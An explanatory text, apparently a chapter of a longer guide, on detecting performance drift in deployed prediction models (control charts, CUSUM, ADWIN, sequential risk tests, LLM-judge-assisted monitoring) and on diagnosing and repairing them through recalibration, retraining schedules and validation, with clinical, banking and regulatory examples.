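In the first two models, calibration worsened within months while the AUC barely moved, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. In the scan model, the AUC fell early too. Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late-arriving data than with changes in the patients. With only four models from one organisation, these associations can't show what caused the decline.

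### Gradual, sudden and seasonal change

The kidney models' performance declined gradually, but other changes are sudden. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% and a hospital temporarily switched the model off, as Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. Sudden changes are easy to see but leave little time to respond. Normal weekly variation may hide a gradual change for a year.

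Some changes in performance recur every year. Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained random forests on 172,345 operations from 2013 and tested them every quarter until 2023 on another 1.57 million. The accuracy of their pneumonia model rose and fell with the seasons, even though the month of surgery was available as an input. A monitor that compares January with the previous July may therefore raise an alarm every winter. Comparing January with earlier Januaries avoids this, but it requires at least a year of earlier data, and several years to tell a normal winter from a bad one.

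The same study shows that an overall figure can hide changes within groups. In the pneumonia model, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened over the decade, while the gap in calibration narrowed. Men made up 91% of the patients, so the overall figures are a poor guide to how the model performs for women. Hospitals that monitor smaller groups separately need longer windows for them. They also have to decide which measure of fairness matters before the measures disagree.

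### Designing a monitor

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims into "simple" and "needs an expert". Each week, staff check a random sample of 400 claims, so the true answers arrive quickly. To build a monitor, the insurer has to settle six things:

1. The measure. Accuracy will do here because the model only sorts claims. If people act on predicted risks, the monitor should include the observed/expected ratio and the calibration slope.
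2. The window, meaning the cases it counts together. At 90% accuracy, a week of 400 claims has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and a day of 80 claims has one of 3.4. Short windows react faster but are noisier.
3. The baseline. Held-out performance from development is the obvious choice, but the first few months of use may be better if the claims or the checkers differ from those in the test data.
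4. The tolerance, which is the largest lasting fall the insurer would accept. It should come from the cost of errors, as in the second section, and not from what the monitor happens to be able to detect.
5. The alarm rule, which turns noisy weekly figures into a decision.
6. The person responsible. Somebody has to receive the alarm and have the authority to switch the model off, and the staff need to know how they will sort claims without it.

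Kopanitsa's findings suggest also tracking the share of missing inputs and how late data arrive. Like the input tests in the previous section, these measures don't require outcome data.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to decide when a machine needs attention. The usual chart raises an alarm when a result falls more than three standard errors below the baseline. For the insurer, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, so the limit is

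90% − 3 × 1.5% = 85.5%.

If nothing changes, a week falls below this limit by chance about once in 740 weeks, or 14 years.

The chart is slow to detect small changes. Suppose true accuracy falls to 88% and stays there. The standard error is now 1.62 points, so the limit is 2.5/1.62 = 1.54 standard errors below the new average. Each week's accuracy has a 6.2% chance of falling below the limit, so the insurer will wait 1/0.062 ≈ 16 weeks on average for an alarm. A fall to 80% would almost certainly trigger the alarm in the first week.

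The chart is slow because it judges each week on its own. Three weeks in a row at 87% are much stronger evidence of a problem than one, but none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence from earlier weeks. To look for a fall from 90% to 88%, the insurer takes the midpoint, 89%, and each week adds the shortfall from it to a running total S that can't go below zero:

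S this week = max(0, S last week + 89 − this week's accuracy in %).

The total tends to shrink by a point a week at 90% accuracy, so it stays near zero, and to grow by a point a week at 88%. If the insurer sets the alarm at 5.6 points, false alarms are about as rare as with the control chart. Weekly results of 88, 87, 89, 88 and 87% give totals of 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week, although every result is well above 85.5%. The CUSUM takes, by a standard approximation, about six weeks on average to detect the fall to 88%, compared with 16 for the chart.

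The insurer has to choose in advance the size of fall the CUSUM is tuned to detect. It can run both rules side by side, but this causes somewhat more false alarms. Both rules assume that weekly results are independent and that the baseline is known exactly. If the 90% baseline was estimated from only 1,000 test claims, the true figure could be 88%, and the CUSUM would soon raise an alarm even though the model hadn't changed.

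### A window that sets its own length

A long window gives precise estimates but mixes old data with new after a change. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, lets the data set the length. It keeps all recent results and tries many ways of cutting them into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

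√(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)), where n = n₀ + n₁,

it discards the older part. The user sets δ, which limits false alarms. While nothing changes, the window grows and the estimates become more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to the cases that came later.

This caution requires a lot of data. With 1,000 cases on each side and δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by 11 percentage points, and with 10,000 on each side, by 3.8. Detecting the insurer's two-point fall with this formula would require about 39,000 claims on each side, and at 400 a week, each side would take nearly two years to collect. Versions that account for the variance need fewer, but ADWIN still suits large data streams better than small samples.

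Davis, Dorn and colleagues had data on about 40,000 operations a quarter, and used a version of ADWIN that reacts only when calibration gets worse. Over ten years, it led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The updates came at irregular intervals that a fixed annual schedule would not have matched. For example, the readmission model was updated twice in 2014 and twice in 2020. The cases left in ADWIN's window after an alarm can also serve as data for the update. In the same group's simulations, reported in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, these windows consisted mainly of cases from after the change.

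### Alarms that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If an analyst applies a 5% test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches certainty if the testing continues indefinitely. The Bonferroni correction fixes this, but it doesn't account for each look reusing most of the data from the previous one, so the test is slower than necessary to detect a real change.

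Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows for unlimited looks and reacts only to harmful shifts. It compares two quantities. The first is the model's risk in the source population, R_P(f). The second is the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all cases since deployment. The test raises an alarm when

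lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the source risk + tolerance.

Analysts calculate the upper bound once. The simplest method, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any loss between 0 and 1. With n held-out cases and an error level δ, it adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured risk. For 5,000 cases and δ = 0.025,

√(ln(40)/10,000) = √(3.69/10,000) = 0.019.

If the model was wrong about 10% of these cases, the upper bound is 11.9%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm line is 13.9%.

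The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. A crude way to ensure this is to divide another 0.025 among all future looks, giving the k-th look a share of 0.61/k², since these shares add up to 1. At the tenth weekly look, the level is 0.025 × 0.0061 = 0.00015. If the analysts have seen 4,000 outcomes by then, with an error rate of 18%, Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(1/0.00015)/8,000) = 0.033, so the lower bound is 14.7% and the alarm sounds. A single look at the level of 0.025 would have had a margin of 0.021, so allowing for repeated looks lowers the bound by 1.2 percentage points here.

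Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which take into account the overlap between looks at the data and the low variance of most losses. With any valid bounds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if the data keep changing, provided that the cases are independent and the loss is bounded.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently harmed the network's performance, although it looks like the mildest distortion to people. The test rarely raised an alarm for distortions that did little damage, whereas a test of the inputs could have raised one for each.

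The running risk rises slowly when a model starts to fail after a long good record. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then 20%. After ten bad weeks, the running risk is only 11.7%, and it takes more than 30 bad weeks to reach the alarm line of 13.9%. The CUSUM above would probably react in the first week or two.

One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. With weekly steps and δ = 0.05, that average could be as short as 20 weeks, so users need a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) introduces another method for finding such changes, with an expected delay that shortens as the shift becomes more harmful.

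### Adding labels made by a model

True labels are often too expensive to collect in large numbers, but a second model can label every case cheaply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. The second model acts as a judge, and a few true labels correct its mistakes:

estimated error = (errors the judge finds in unlabelled cases) + (true errors in labelled cases) − (errors the judge finds in labelled cases).

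Suppose a chatbot gives 1,600 answers, and experts check a random 100 of them. The judge marks 12% of the unchecked answers as wrong. Among the checked ones, it marks 13% as wrong, but the experts find that 18% are. The judge's figure for the checked answers is 5 points too low, so the estimated share of wrong answers is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate, because the judge's bias affects both the 12% and the 13% and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

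The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts'. Suppose the judge and the experts each mark 20% of answers as wrong, and there are 15 unchecked answers for every checked one. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance of the estimate is 47% of what the expert labels alone would give, a slightly larger reduction than doubling the number of labels would achieve. If the correlation is only 0.4, the variance is 127%, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both judge terms by a weight, which they keep re-estimating from recent data. They then apply the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The combined estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes its bounds wider, so the judge must reduce the variance enough to offset this.

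In their experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The table shows roughly when each method raised the alarm.

| Task | Risk exceeds the tolerated level | True labels only | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | 530 | 500 |

A third method, which used no true labels after deployment, raised no alarm on the images during the experiment.

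In the language-model test, a small model called Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions on medicine, common sense and other subjects. From step 200, the researchers added questions chosen to be too hard for it. Using a judge cut the delay between the risk crossing the threshold and the alarm from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the alarm came at about step 450, a delay of 170 steps.

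These savings are useful but modest, and the researchers allowed a generous total false-alarm probability of 25%. A stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. The method also requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population. If experts check only answers that users complain about, the correction is wrong and the method's guarantees no longer hold.

### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

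Kopanitsa reports that outcomes took one to three days to become available for the ward deterioration model, three to 14 days for sepsis and two to eight weeks for the outpatient diagnoses. This delay adds to the time an alarm rule needs. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still controls false alarms when labels arrive in delayed batches, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

Comparing a model's predictions with the outcomes recorded so far is misleading if the prediction period hasn't ended. Suppose a bank predicts that 800 of 10,000 new borrowers will default within a year, and 200 have done so after three months. Comparing 200 with 800 makes the model look far too pessimistic, because most defaults are still to come. The bank can wait until the year is over or compare the group with earlier borrowers three months into their loans. If 160 in 10,000 borrowers in the development data had defaulted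 by then, the new group's three-month default rate is 25% higher. Treating this as an early warning assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed, since the rate would also rise if borrowers were defaulting sooner but not more often.

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital may test only the patients its model flags. Even if it also tests some of the others, the measured sensitivity can be too high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom have it. The hospital tests everyone flagged and a random 10% of the other 900, and finds 2 of the 20 remaining cases. Sensitivity calculated from the known cases is 30/32, or 94%, but the true sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%.

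The hospital can correct this because it chose the 10% at random. Each case found among them represents ten, so the estimated total is 30 + 2 × 10 = 50, and the estimated sensitivity is 60%. The estimate is very uncertain because only two cases were found, but it has no systematic error. This simple weighting would not work if doctors had picked the patients who looked ill. A bank can likewise approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept the losses to measure how its model performs.

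### Predictions that change outcomes

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate if nobody acted. Nurses respond to the warnings and prevent half of these events. Measured precision then falls from 40% to 20%, because the 20 patients whose deterioration was prevented count as false alarms. Precision measured this way falls further when staff prevent more events. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it repeats the mistake of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

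ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. In it, models that predicted death or kidney damage could impair their own later performance and that of other models that learn from the same records. The heart-attack model T-MACS may face the same problem. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating T-MACS, warns that using the model changes how its inputs relate to the outcome.

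This may also explain part of Kopanitsa's findings. Ward staff received the deterioration model's scores, and if they treated high-risk patients successfully, the highest predictions would be too high, which would lower the calibration slope. The study cannot separate this effect from the model's ordinary ageing.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with a cost:

- Withhold the predictions for a small random group of patients, whose outcomes show how accurate the model is without a response. If 4% of 1,000 monthly patients deteriorate and the hospital withholds 5% of predictions, it observes two such events a month, so it needs about four years to collect 100. Withholding a warning that is known to save lives would also be hard to defend.
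- Record what staff did after each prediction, and use causal methods to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This fails if staff responded to signs that nobody recorded.
- Introduce the model in some wards before others, in random order, and compare the patients' outcomes. This shows whether the model helps, which matters more than its accuracy, but it is only possible once.
- Monitor the whole process after that, including how often staff respond to warnings and how many patients deteriorate in total. If precision falls while total deteriorations also fall, the warnings may be working.

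### What the rules require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which performance measure to use, over what period to calculate it, or how much change is acceptable. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check which date now applies to their system.

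In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance appears in *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and in parallel letters from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. It includes monitoring in its principles but sets no enforceable standards, and the FDIC says that banks will not face criticism for departing from it, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary predictive models, such as credit scores, but not generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

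*Super Intelligence* (2026), which the OCC published in November, is a framework for examiners who review banks' use of what the OCC calls "super intelligence", including agents. It has a section on performance monitoring, but Newsroom America reports that it creates no new expectations for banks. American banks that monitor their models closely therefore do so mostly because errors cost them money.

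Many hospitals use predictive models that they have never tested locally. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals that Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data. A hospital could answer yes after a single test, so the share that monitors its models continuously is probably lower.

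## Finding the cause of a drop and repairing the model

When monitoring confirms that a model has got worse, developers should find the cause first and then choose the smallest repair that deals with it. If they retrain the model on the latest data and those records came from a broken pipeline, the model learns the fault, and its predictions go wrong again once someone repairs the pipeline.

### The order of diagnosis

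It makes sense to check for four causes in this order:

1. The data pipeline. Compare the share of missing values, zeros and failed matches with the share during development, and check units and software versions. Run the deployed software on some old cases to confirm that it still gives the old predictions.
2. The outcome definition. Find out whether anyone has changed the codes, the test or the people who record the outcome, and have one person relabel a sample of old and new cases by a single rule. As Dutta and colleagues' sepsis study showed, a new definition alone can look like a failing model.
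3. The population. Check whether the model now sees more of the cases it always found hard, or kinds of case it never saw in training.
4. The relation between inputs and outcome. Suspect this only when the first three cannot explain the drop.

The order matters because the earlier problems can look like the later ones. After the join failed in the shop example, customers with no recorded purchases became much less likely to leave, which looks like a change in behaviour. Leest and colleagues also found, with the streaming service, that the most obvious fault is not always the most harmful.

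### Dividing a drop between two causes

A drop in accuracy often has more than one cause. Suppose the number-plate reader from an earlier section reads 95% of daytime photos and 70% of night-time photos correctly, and 90% of its photos are taken in the daytime. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%. A year later, only 40% of the photos are taken in the daytime, and a new glass building reflects the sun into the lens, which has reduced daytime accuracy to 85%. Overall accuracy is now 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 70% = 76%, a drop of 16.5 percentage points.

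To divide the drop, an analyst can change one thing at a time and recalculate. The answer depends on which comes first.

| Order | Overall accuracy | Points due to the mix | Points due to daytime accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 92.5% → 80% → 76% | 12.5 | 4 |
| Daytime accuracy first | 92.5% → 83.5% → 76% | 7.5 | 9 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | | 10 | 6.5 |

The two orders differ by 5 points because the ten-point fall in daytime accuracy affects 90% of photos under the old mix and 40% under the new one. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each cause's effect over all possible orders. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it to divide a performance drop among several causes, for models that outline structures in scans. The work grows quickly with the number of causes. Five causes can occur in 120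 orders, and the calculation requires the model's performance under 32 combinations of old and new conditions.

The Shapley value divides the blame evenly, but it doesn't predict how much a repair will improve accuracy. Shading the lens would raise accuracy from 76% to 80%. That gain of 4 points is what matters when deciding whether to pay for the shade, and it is smaller than the Shapley value of 6.5 points because most photos are now taken at night.

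### Comparing populations where they overlap

The number-plate calculation works because both periods include daytime and night-time photos. If the new population contains cases that the old one lacked, nobody can know how accurate the model would have been on them under the old conditions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the two relations only on inputs that both populations share.

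Suppose half the source population is young and half middle-aged, while half the target population is middle-aged and half old. The model's error is 4% for the young and 10% for the middle-aged in the source, an average of 7%. In the target it is 16% for the middle-aged and 30% for the old, an average of 23%. The shared population consists of the middle-aged, and the increase of 16 points splits into three steps:

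- from the source to the shared population, 10% − 7% = 3 points, because the shared cases are harder than the average source case;
- within the shared population, 16% − 10% = 6 points, because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed;
- from the shared population to the target, 23% − 16% = 7 points, because the target includes old people, on whom the model does worse.

Real populations overlap by degrees. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs in the source and target, Cai and colleagues define the shared density as

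s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both are high. A classifier that separates the two populations supplies the weights. When it trains on equal numbers from each, a source case gets a weight equal to its probability of being a target case, and a target case gets a weight equal to its probability of being a source case. Unlike the weights in importance weighting, these can't exceed 1, so a few unusual cases cannot dominate the estimate.

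In one application, a model trained on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was correct for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment, with a standard error of about one point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two differences in population. This suggested that the model was missing an input. It had no information about education, and people in Maryland have more education on average. After Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

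The researchers had left education out on purpose, so they knew what to look for. A real team might have tried several inputs before finding the right one. The example also shows that whether the relation between inputs and outcome appears to have changed depends on which inputs were recorded. Once education is included, the same difference between the states becomes a difference in population. The method needs outcomes from the target, compares only two populations at a time, and works only for losses that are averages over cases, which excludes F1.

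Newer methods look for more detail than a split into population and relation, which *ShapShift* (2026) describes as coarse-grained. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup lost a lot of performance, then tests which simple shifts could explain the losses. The data can reject each proposed explanation, whereas some earlier methods assumed the explanation was right and only measured the size of its effect.

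### Matching the repair to the cause

The table lists repairs from the least to the most intrusive.

| Finding | Repair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Software records inputs wrongly | Fix the pipeline | Access to the system, but no new outcomes |
| Predicted risks are too high or too low on average | Shift the intercept | Enough outcomes to estimate one number |
| Predicted risks are also too extreme or not extreme enough | Recalibrate slope and intercept | Enough outcomes to estimate two numbers |
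| Hard but familiar cases are more common | Reweight the old training data and refit | New inputs, and an unchanged relation |
| The relation has changed, or there are new kinds of case | Retrain, perhaps with new inputs | Many new outcomes |
| The inputs no longer predict the outcome, or the purpose has changed | Replace the model | A new development and validation |

Shifting the intercept adds the same constant to every patient's score, and recalibrating the slope also multiplies every score by a constant. Neither changes the ranking of patients (unless the slope is negative), so neither can repair a fall in AUC. But if the ranking is still good, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as re-estimating the whole model, according to the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*.

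The best evidence on how far to go in repairing a model comes from Ma, Jia and Zhang's *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026). They used 14 questionnaire answers from American high-school students in 2015 to build a score that identifies those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four surveys. In 2017 the calibration intercept was −0.27, so a predicted risk of 20% should have been about 16%.

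They then repaired the score using between 250 and 4,000 students from each new survey and tested the repaired versions on other students. With 250 students, of whom only about 19 to 27 had reported an attempt, refitting the whole model lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Shifting the intercept worked better than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 students, the shifted score met the researchers' standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for the refitted one. In 2021 the original score was already well calibrated, and updating it mostly added noise.

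Refitting could improve little here because the ranking had never deteriorated. Ma and colleagues also refitted from scratch, and did not test methods that start from the old coefficients and adjust them only as far as the new data justify. Their result is strong evidence against refitting on a few dozen events, but not against refitting in general.

Their data also suggest that the cause of a drop doesn't fully determine the repair. Between 2015 and 2019, changes in students' other answers would have raised the expected frequency of attempts by 1.1 percentage points, while a change in the relation between those answers and attempts lowered it by about 0.8. The table lists a changed relation as a reason to retrain, but shifting the intercept was enough here because the calibration slope stayed close to 1. The cause can therefore suggest which repair to try first, and the error that remains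 on new cases shows whether a larger one is needed.

Binuya and colleagues describe a formal way to make this choice, called a closed testing procedure. It compares how well the candidate updates fit the new data and selects the most conservative one that gives a statistically significant improvement. In their review, they found no guidance on updating complex models such as deep neural networks, for which the intermediate kinds of update are less well studied.

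### Correcting for a new prevalence

If only the outcome's frequency has changed, developers can correct the predicted risks before any new outcomes arrive. Suppose 20% of patients had a disease when developers trained a model, and at its usual threshold the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It now flags 38% of patients. Under label shift the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so if π is the new prevalence,

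0.38 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = (0.38 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.40.

The odds of disease in the whole population have risen from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, a factor of 2.67, and every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying by 2.67 gives 1.14, so the corrected risk is 1.14/2.14 = 53%. This is equivalent to adding ln 2.67 = 0.98 to the intercept, provided that the original risks were well calibrated.

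With 200 new patients, the 95% interval for the flagged share is 38% ± 7 points. Dividing by 0.7 widens the interval, so the estimated prevalence is 40% ± 10 points. For a weak test with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the divisor would be only 0.2, and the interval would be too wide to be useful.

A more serious danger is that the shift is of another kind. Before the join failed, the shop's model flagged 67% of the customers who left and 14% of those who stayed. Afterwards it flags 60% of all customers, and the formula gives a new leaving rate of

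(0.60 − 0.136) / (0.667 − 0.136) = 87%,

although the true rate is still 12%. Covariate shift also breaks the correction, as at the flu clinic where schools began sending every feverish child. One useful check is to repeat the calculation at a second threshold. If the two estimates of prevalence differ by more than chance, label shift is not the whole explanation. Agreement doesn't prove that it is, so developers should still confirm the estimate with a small random sample of outcomes.

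### How often to update

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years of using a model at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model predicts at arrival which children the hospital will admit, and the sum of the predicted risks is a forecast of the beds needed, about 38 a day. The table shows some of the ten retraining schedules they compared.

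| Retraining | Mean AUC | Average error, beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Without retraining, the AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the bed error in 2024 was 10.6. Williams and colleagues conclude that monthly retraining is enough. That is plausible, but they only failed to find a difference from weekly retraining, which is weaker than showing that there is none. They also did not try shifting the intercept each month. Since the old model mainly erred by predicting too few admissions, this much simpler repair might have achieved a good part of the gain.

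*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years at an emergency department. Retraining the model every six months raised the mean AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining it quarterly gave no further improvement (0.892).

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the schedule should weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of future errors. A simple version shows how. Suppose each retraining costs C and restores the model fully, after which the weekly cost of its errors grows by g every week. Retraining every T weeks then costs about C/T + gT/2 a week, which is lowest at

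T = √(2C/g).

If C is $20,000 and g is $100, the best interval is 20 weeks, at a cost of $2,000 a week. Halving or doubling the interval raises the cost to only $2,500 a week, so the exact choice matters little. But models rarely decline this steadily. At Perth, most of the change in patients came after January 2022, when covid-19 spread in Western Australia. The method in *When to retrain a machine learning model* instead forecasts future performance and updates the forecast as results come in.

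A team can also wait for a monitor to raise an alarm before updating the model. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study of a kidney-injury model in which monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. The monitored model was better calibrated than the original. However, an alarm based on pooled results does not ensure that the model performs well for each group. In the ten-year study of operations at veterans' hospitals, Davis and colleagues found that updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened gaps in performance between groups.

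### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

When predictions change outcomes, as described in the previous section, they also affect the next model's training data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this problem for the fourth version of Scotland's score for predicting emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them.

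Suppose 40% of a group of patients deteriorate without treatment and 20% with it, and staff treat every group with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model correctly predicts the untreated risk of 40%, so staff treat the group and 20% deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 20%, so staff stop treating the group and 40% deteriorate. With each retraining, the model fits its training data but mispredicts the next period, and half the time patients miss treatment that would have helped them.

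*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites mathematical results showing that repeated retraining converges instead if the loss has a suitable shape and the model's influence on outcomes is small. The sudden switch at 30% in the example violates that condition. Even a stable result may be wrong for deciding whom to treat, because it describes the risk under current treatment. The hospital needs the risk without treatment, which it can estimate only by the methods in the previous section, such as withholding some predictions at random.

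### Training for stability in advance

To avoid having to repair a model later, developers with data from several hospitals or periods can try to train it to use only the patterns that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, trains a network to represent the inputs so that the same final classifier is best in every setting. The network should then rely less on shortcuts that work at one hospital and fail at another.

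There is a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, explain that for linear models, the coefficients β that describe how the inputs cause the outcome are also those that minimise the worst-case risk,

max over P of E_P[(Y − Xβ)²],

for particular classes of shifted distributions P. Shifts of this kind can be arbitrarily strong without breaking the causal relation, whereas they can break a correlation that arises from a hidden common cause.

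Fully causal coefficients may predict worse under ordinary conditions. Anchor regression, which Bühlmann and Ćevid review, offers a compromise. It uses a recorded source of variation, such as the hospital, to split the squared error into a part that the hospital explains and a part that it doesn't. It then multiplies the explained part by a factor γ and minimizes the sum. Suppose model A has an unexplained part of 9 and an explained part of 4, while model B has 13 and 1. Under ordinary least squares, where γ = 1, A has the lower total, 13 compared with 14. With γ = 5, B has the lower total, 18 compared with 29, because its errors vary less between hospitals. The user has to choose γ by judging how much more the next hospital will differ from those in the data than they differ from each other.

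In practice, specialised training has often failed to beat ordinary training, which minimises the average error. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a test bed called DomainBed from seven collections of images. Each collection covers several settings, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained models on all but one setting and tested them on the one left out. They compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, giving each method 20 attempts at choosing hyperparameters, and trained 45,900 networks in total. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods across the collections.

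Ordinary training also beat the best results in earlier papers, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on one collection and 67.5% to 65.5% on another. This comparison is less fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on some of the collections. Still, it suggests that some of the progress credited to new methods came from differences in networks and tuning. Many earlier papers had not explained how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data to do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing settings without the test data.

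Cai and colleagues used their decomposition to find out why one of these methods, DANN, helps less than hoped. DANN trains a network so that its internal features look alike in the source and the target. With ordinary training, accuracy dropped by about 7.4 points between satellite photos from before 2013 and those from after 2016, almost all of it because the distribution of the features differed. With DANN, that part of the drop shrank to 1.7 points, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels grew from zero to 5.3. DANN had made the two populations look alike partly by discarding information that the labels depended on.

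More recent work has not overturned DomainBed's conclusion. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no current method had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training, though they relied on earlier benchmarks rather than a new comparison of training methods. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that shortcuts still work on the test data of many such benchmarks, the scores may understate the benefit of specialised methods. For now, a developer should use well-tuned ordinary training unless a specialised method does better on hospitals or periods left out of training.

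### Validating the updated model

The evidence for the original model applies only partly to an updated one. Developers should test the updated model on recent cases that they did not use for the update, against the tolerances they set for the original. They also need to review any threshold for action. After the prevalence correction above, a rule to act at a predicted risk of 50% applies to everyone whose old predicted risk was at least 27%, so staff could face many more alerts.

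Comparing the old and new versions case by case can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose the old model ranks 80 of 100 pairs of patients correctly, and the new model ranks 74 of those 80 correctly, plus 12 of the other 20. The AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.86, but the new model gets six pairs wrong that the old one got right, and staff used to the old model would have no reason to expect those mistakes.

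Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 visits to simulate two updates to a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. One update retrained the model on the old inputs, and the other also added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have. Adding the results made the model better overall but worse at identifying admitted patients who had no results yet. When each model flagged the 20% of patients at highest risk, the version with laboratory results caught 4.2% of the admitted patients without results, compared with 18.8% for the version retrained on the old inputs alone. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

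Part of this is to be expected from a better model, since doctors order fewer tests for healthier patients, and calibration among the untested patients improved. It would still be a bad result for a hospital that uses the list to decide whom to examine first, because the patients who drop off are the ones staff know least about. Using separate thresholds for patients with and without test results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. Siddappa and colleagues recommend checking how an update affects such patients before deploying it.

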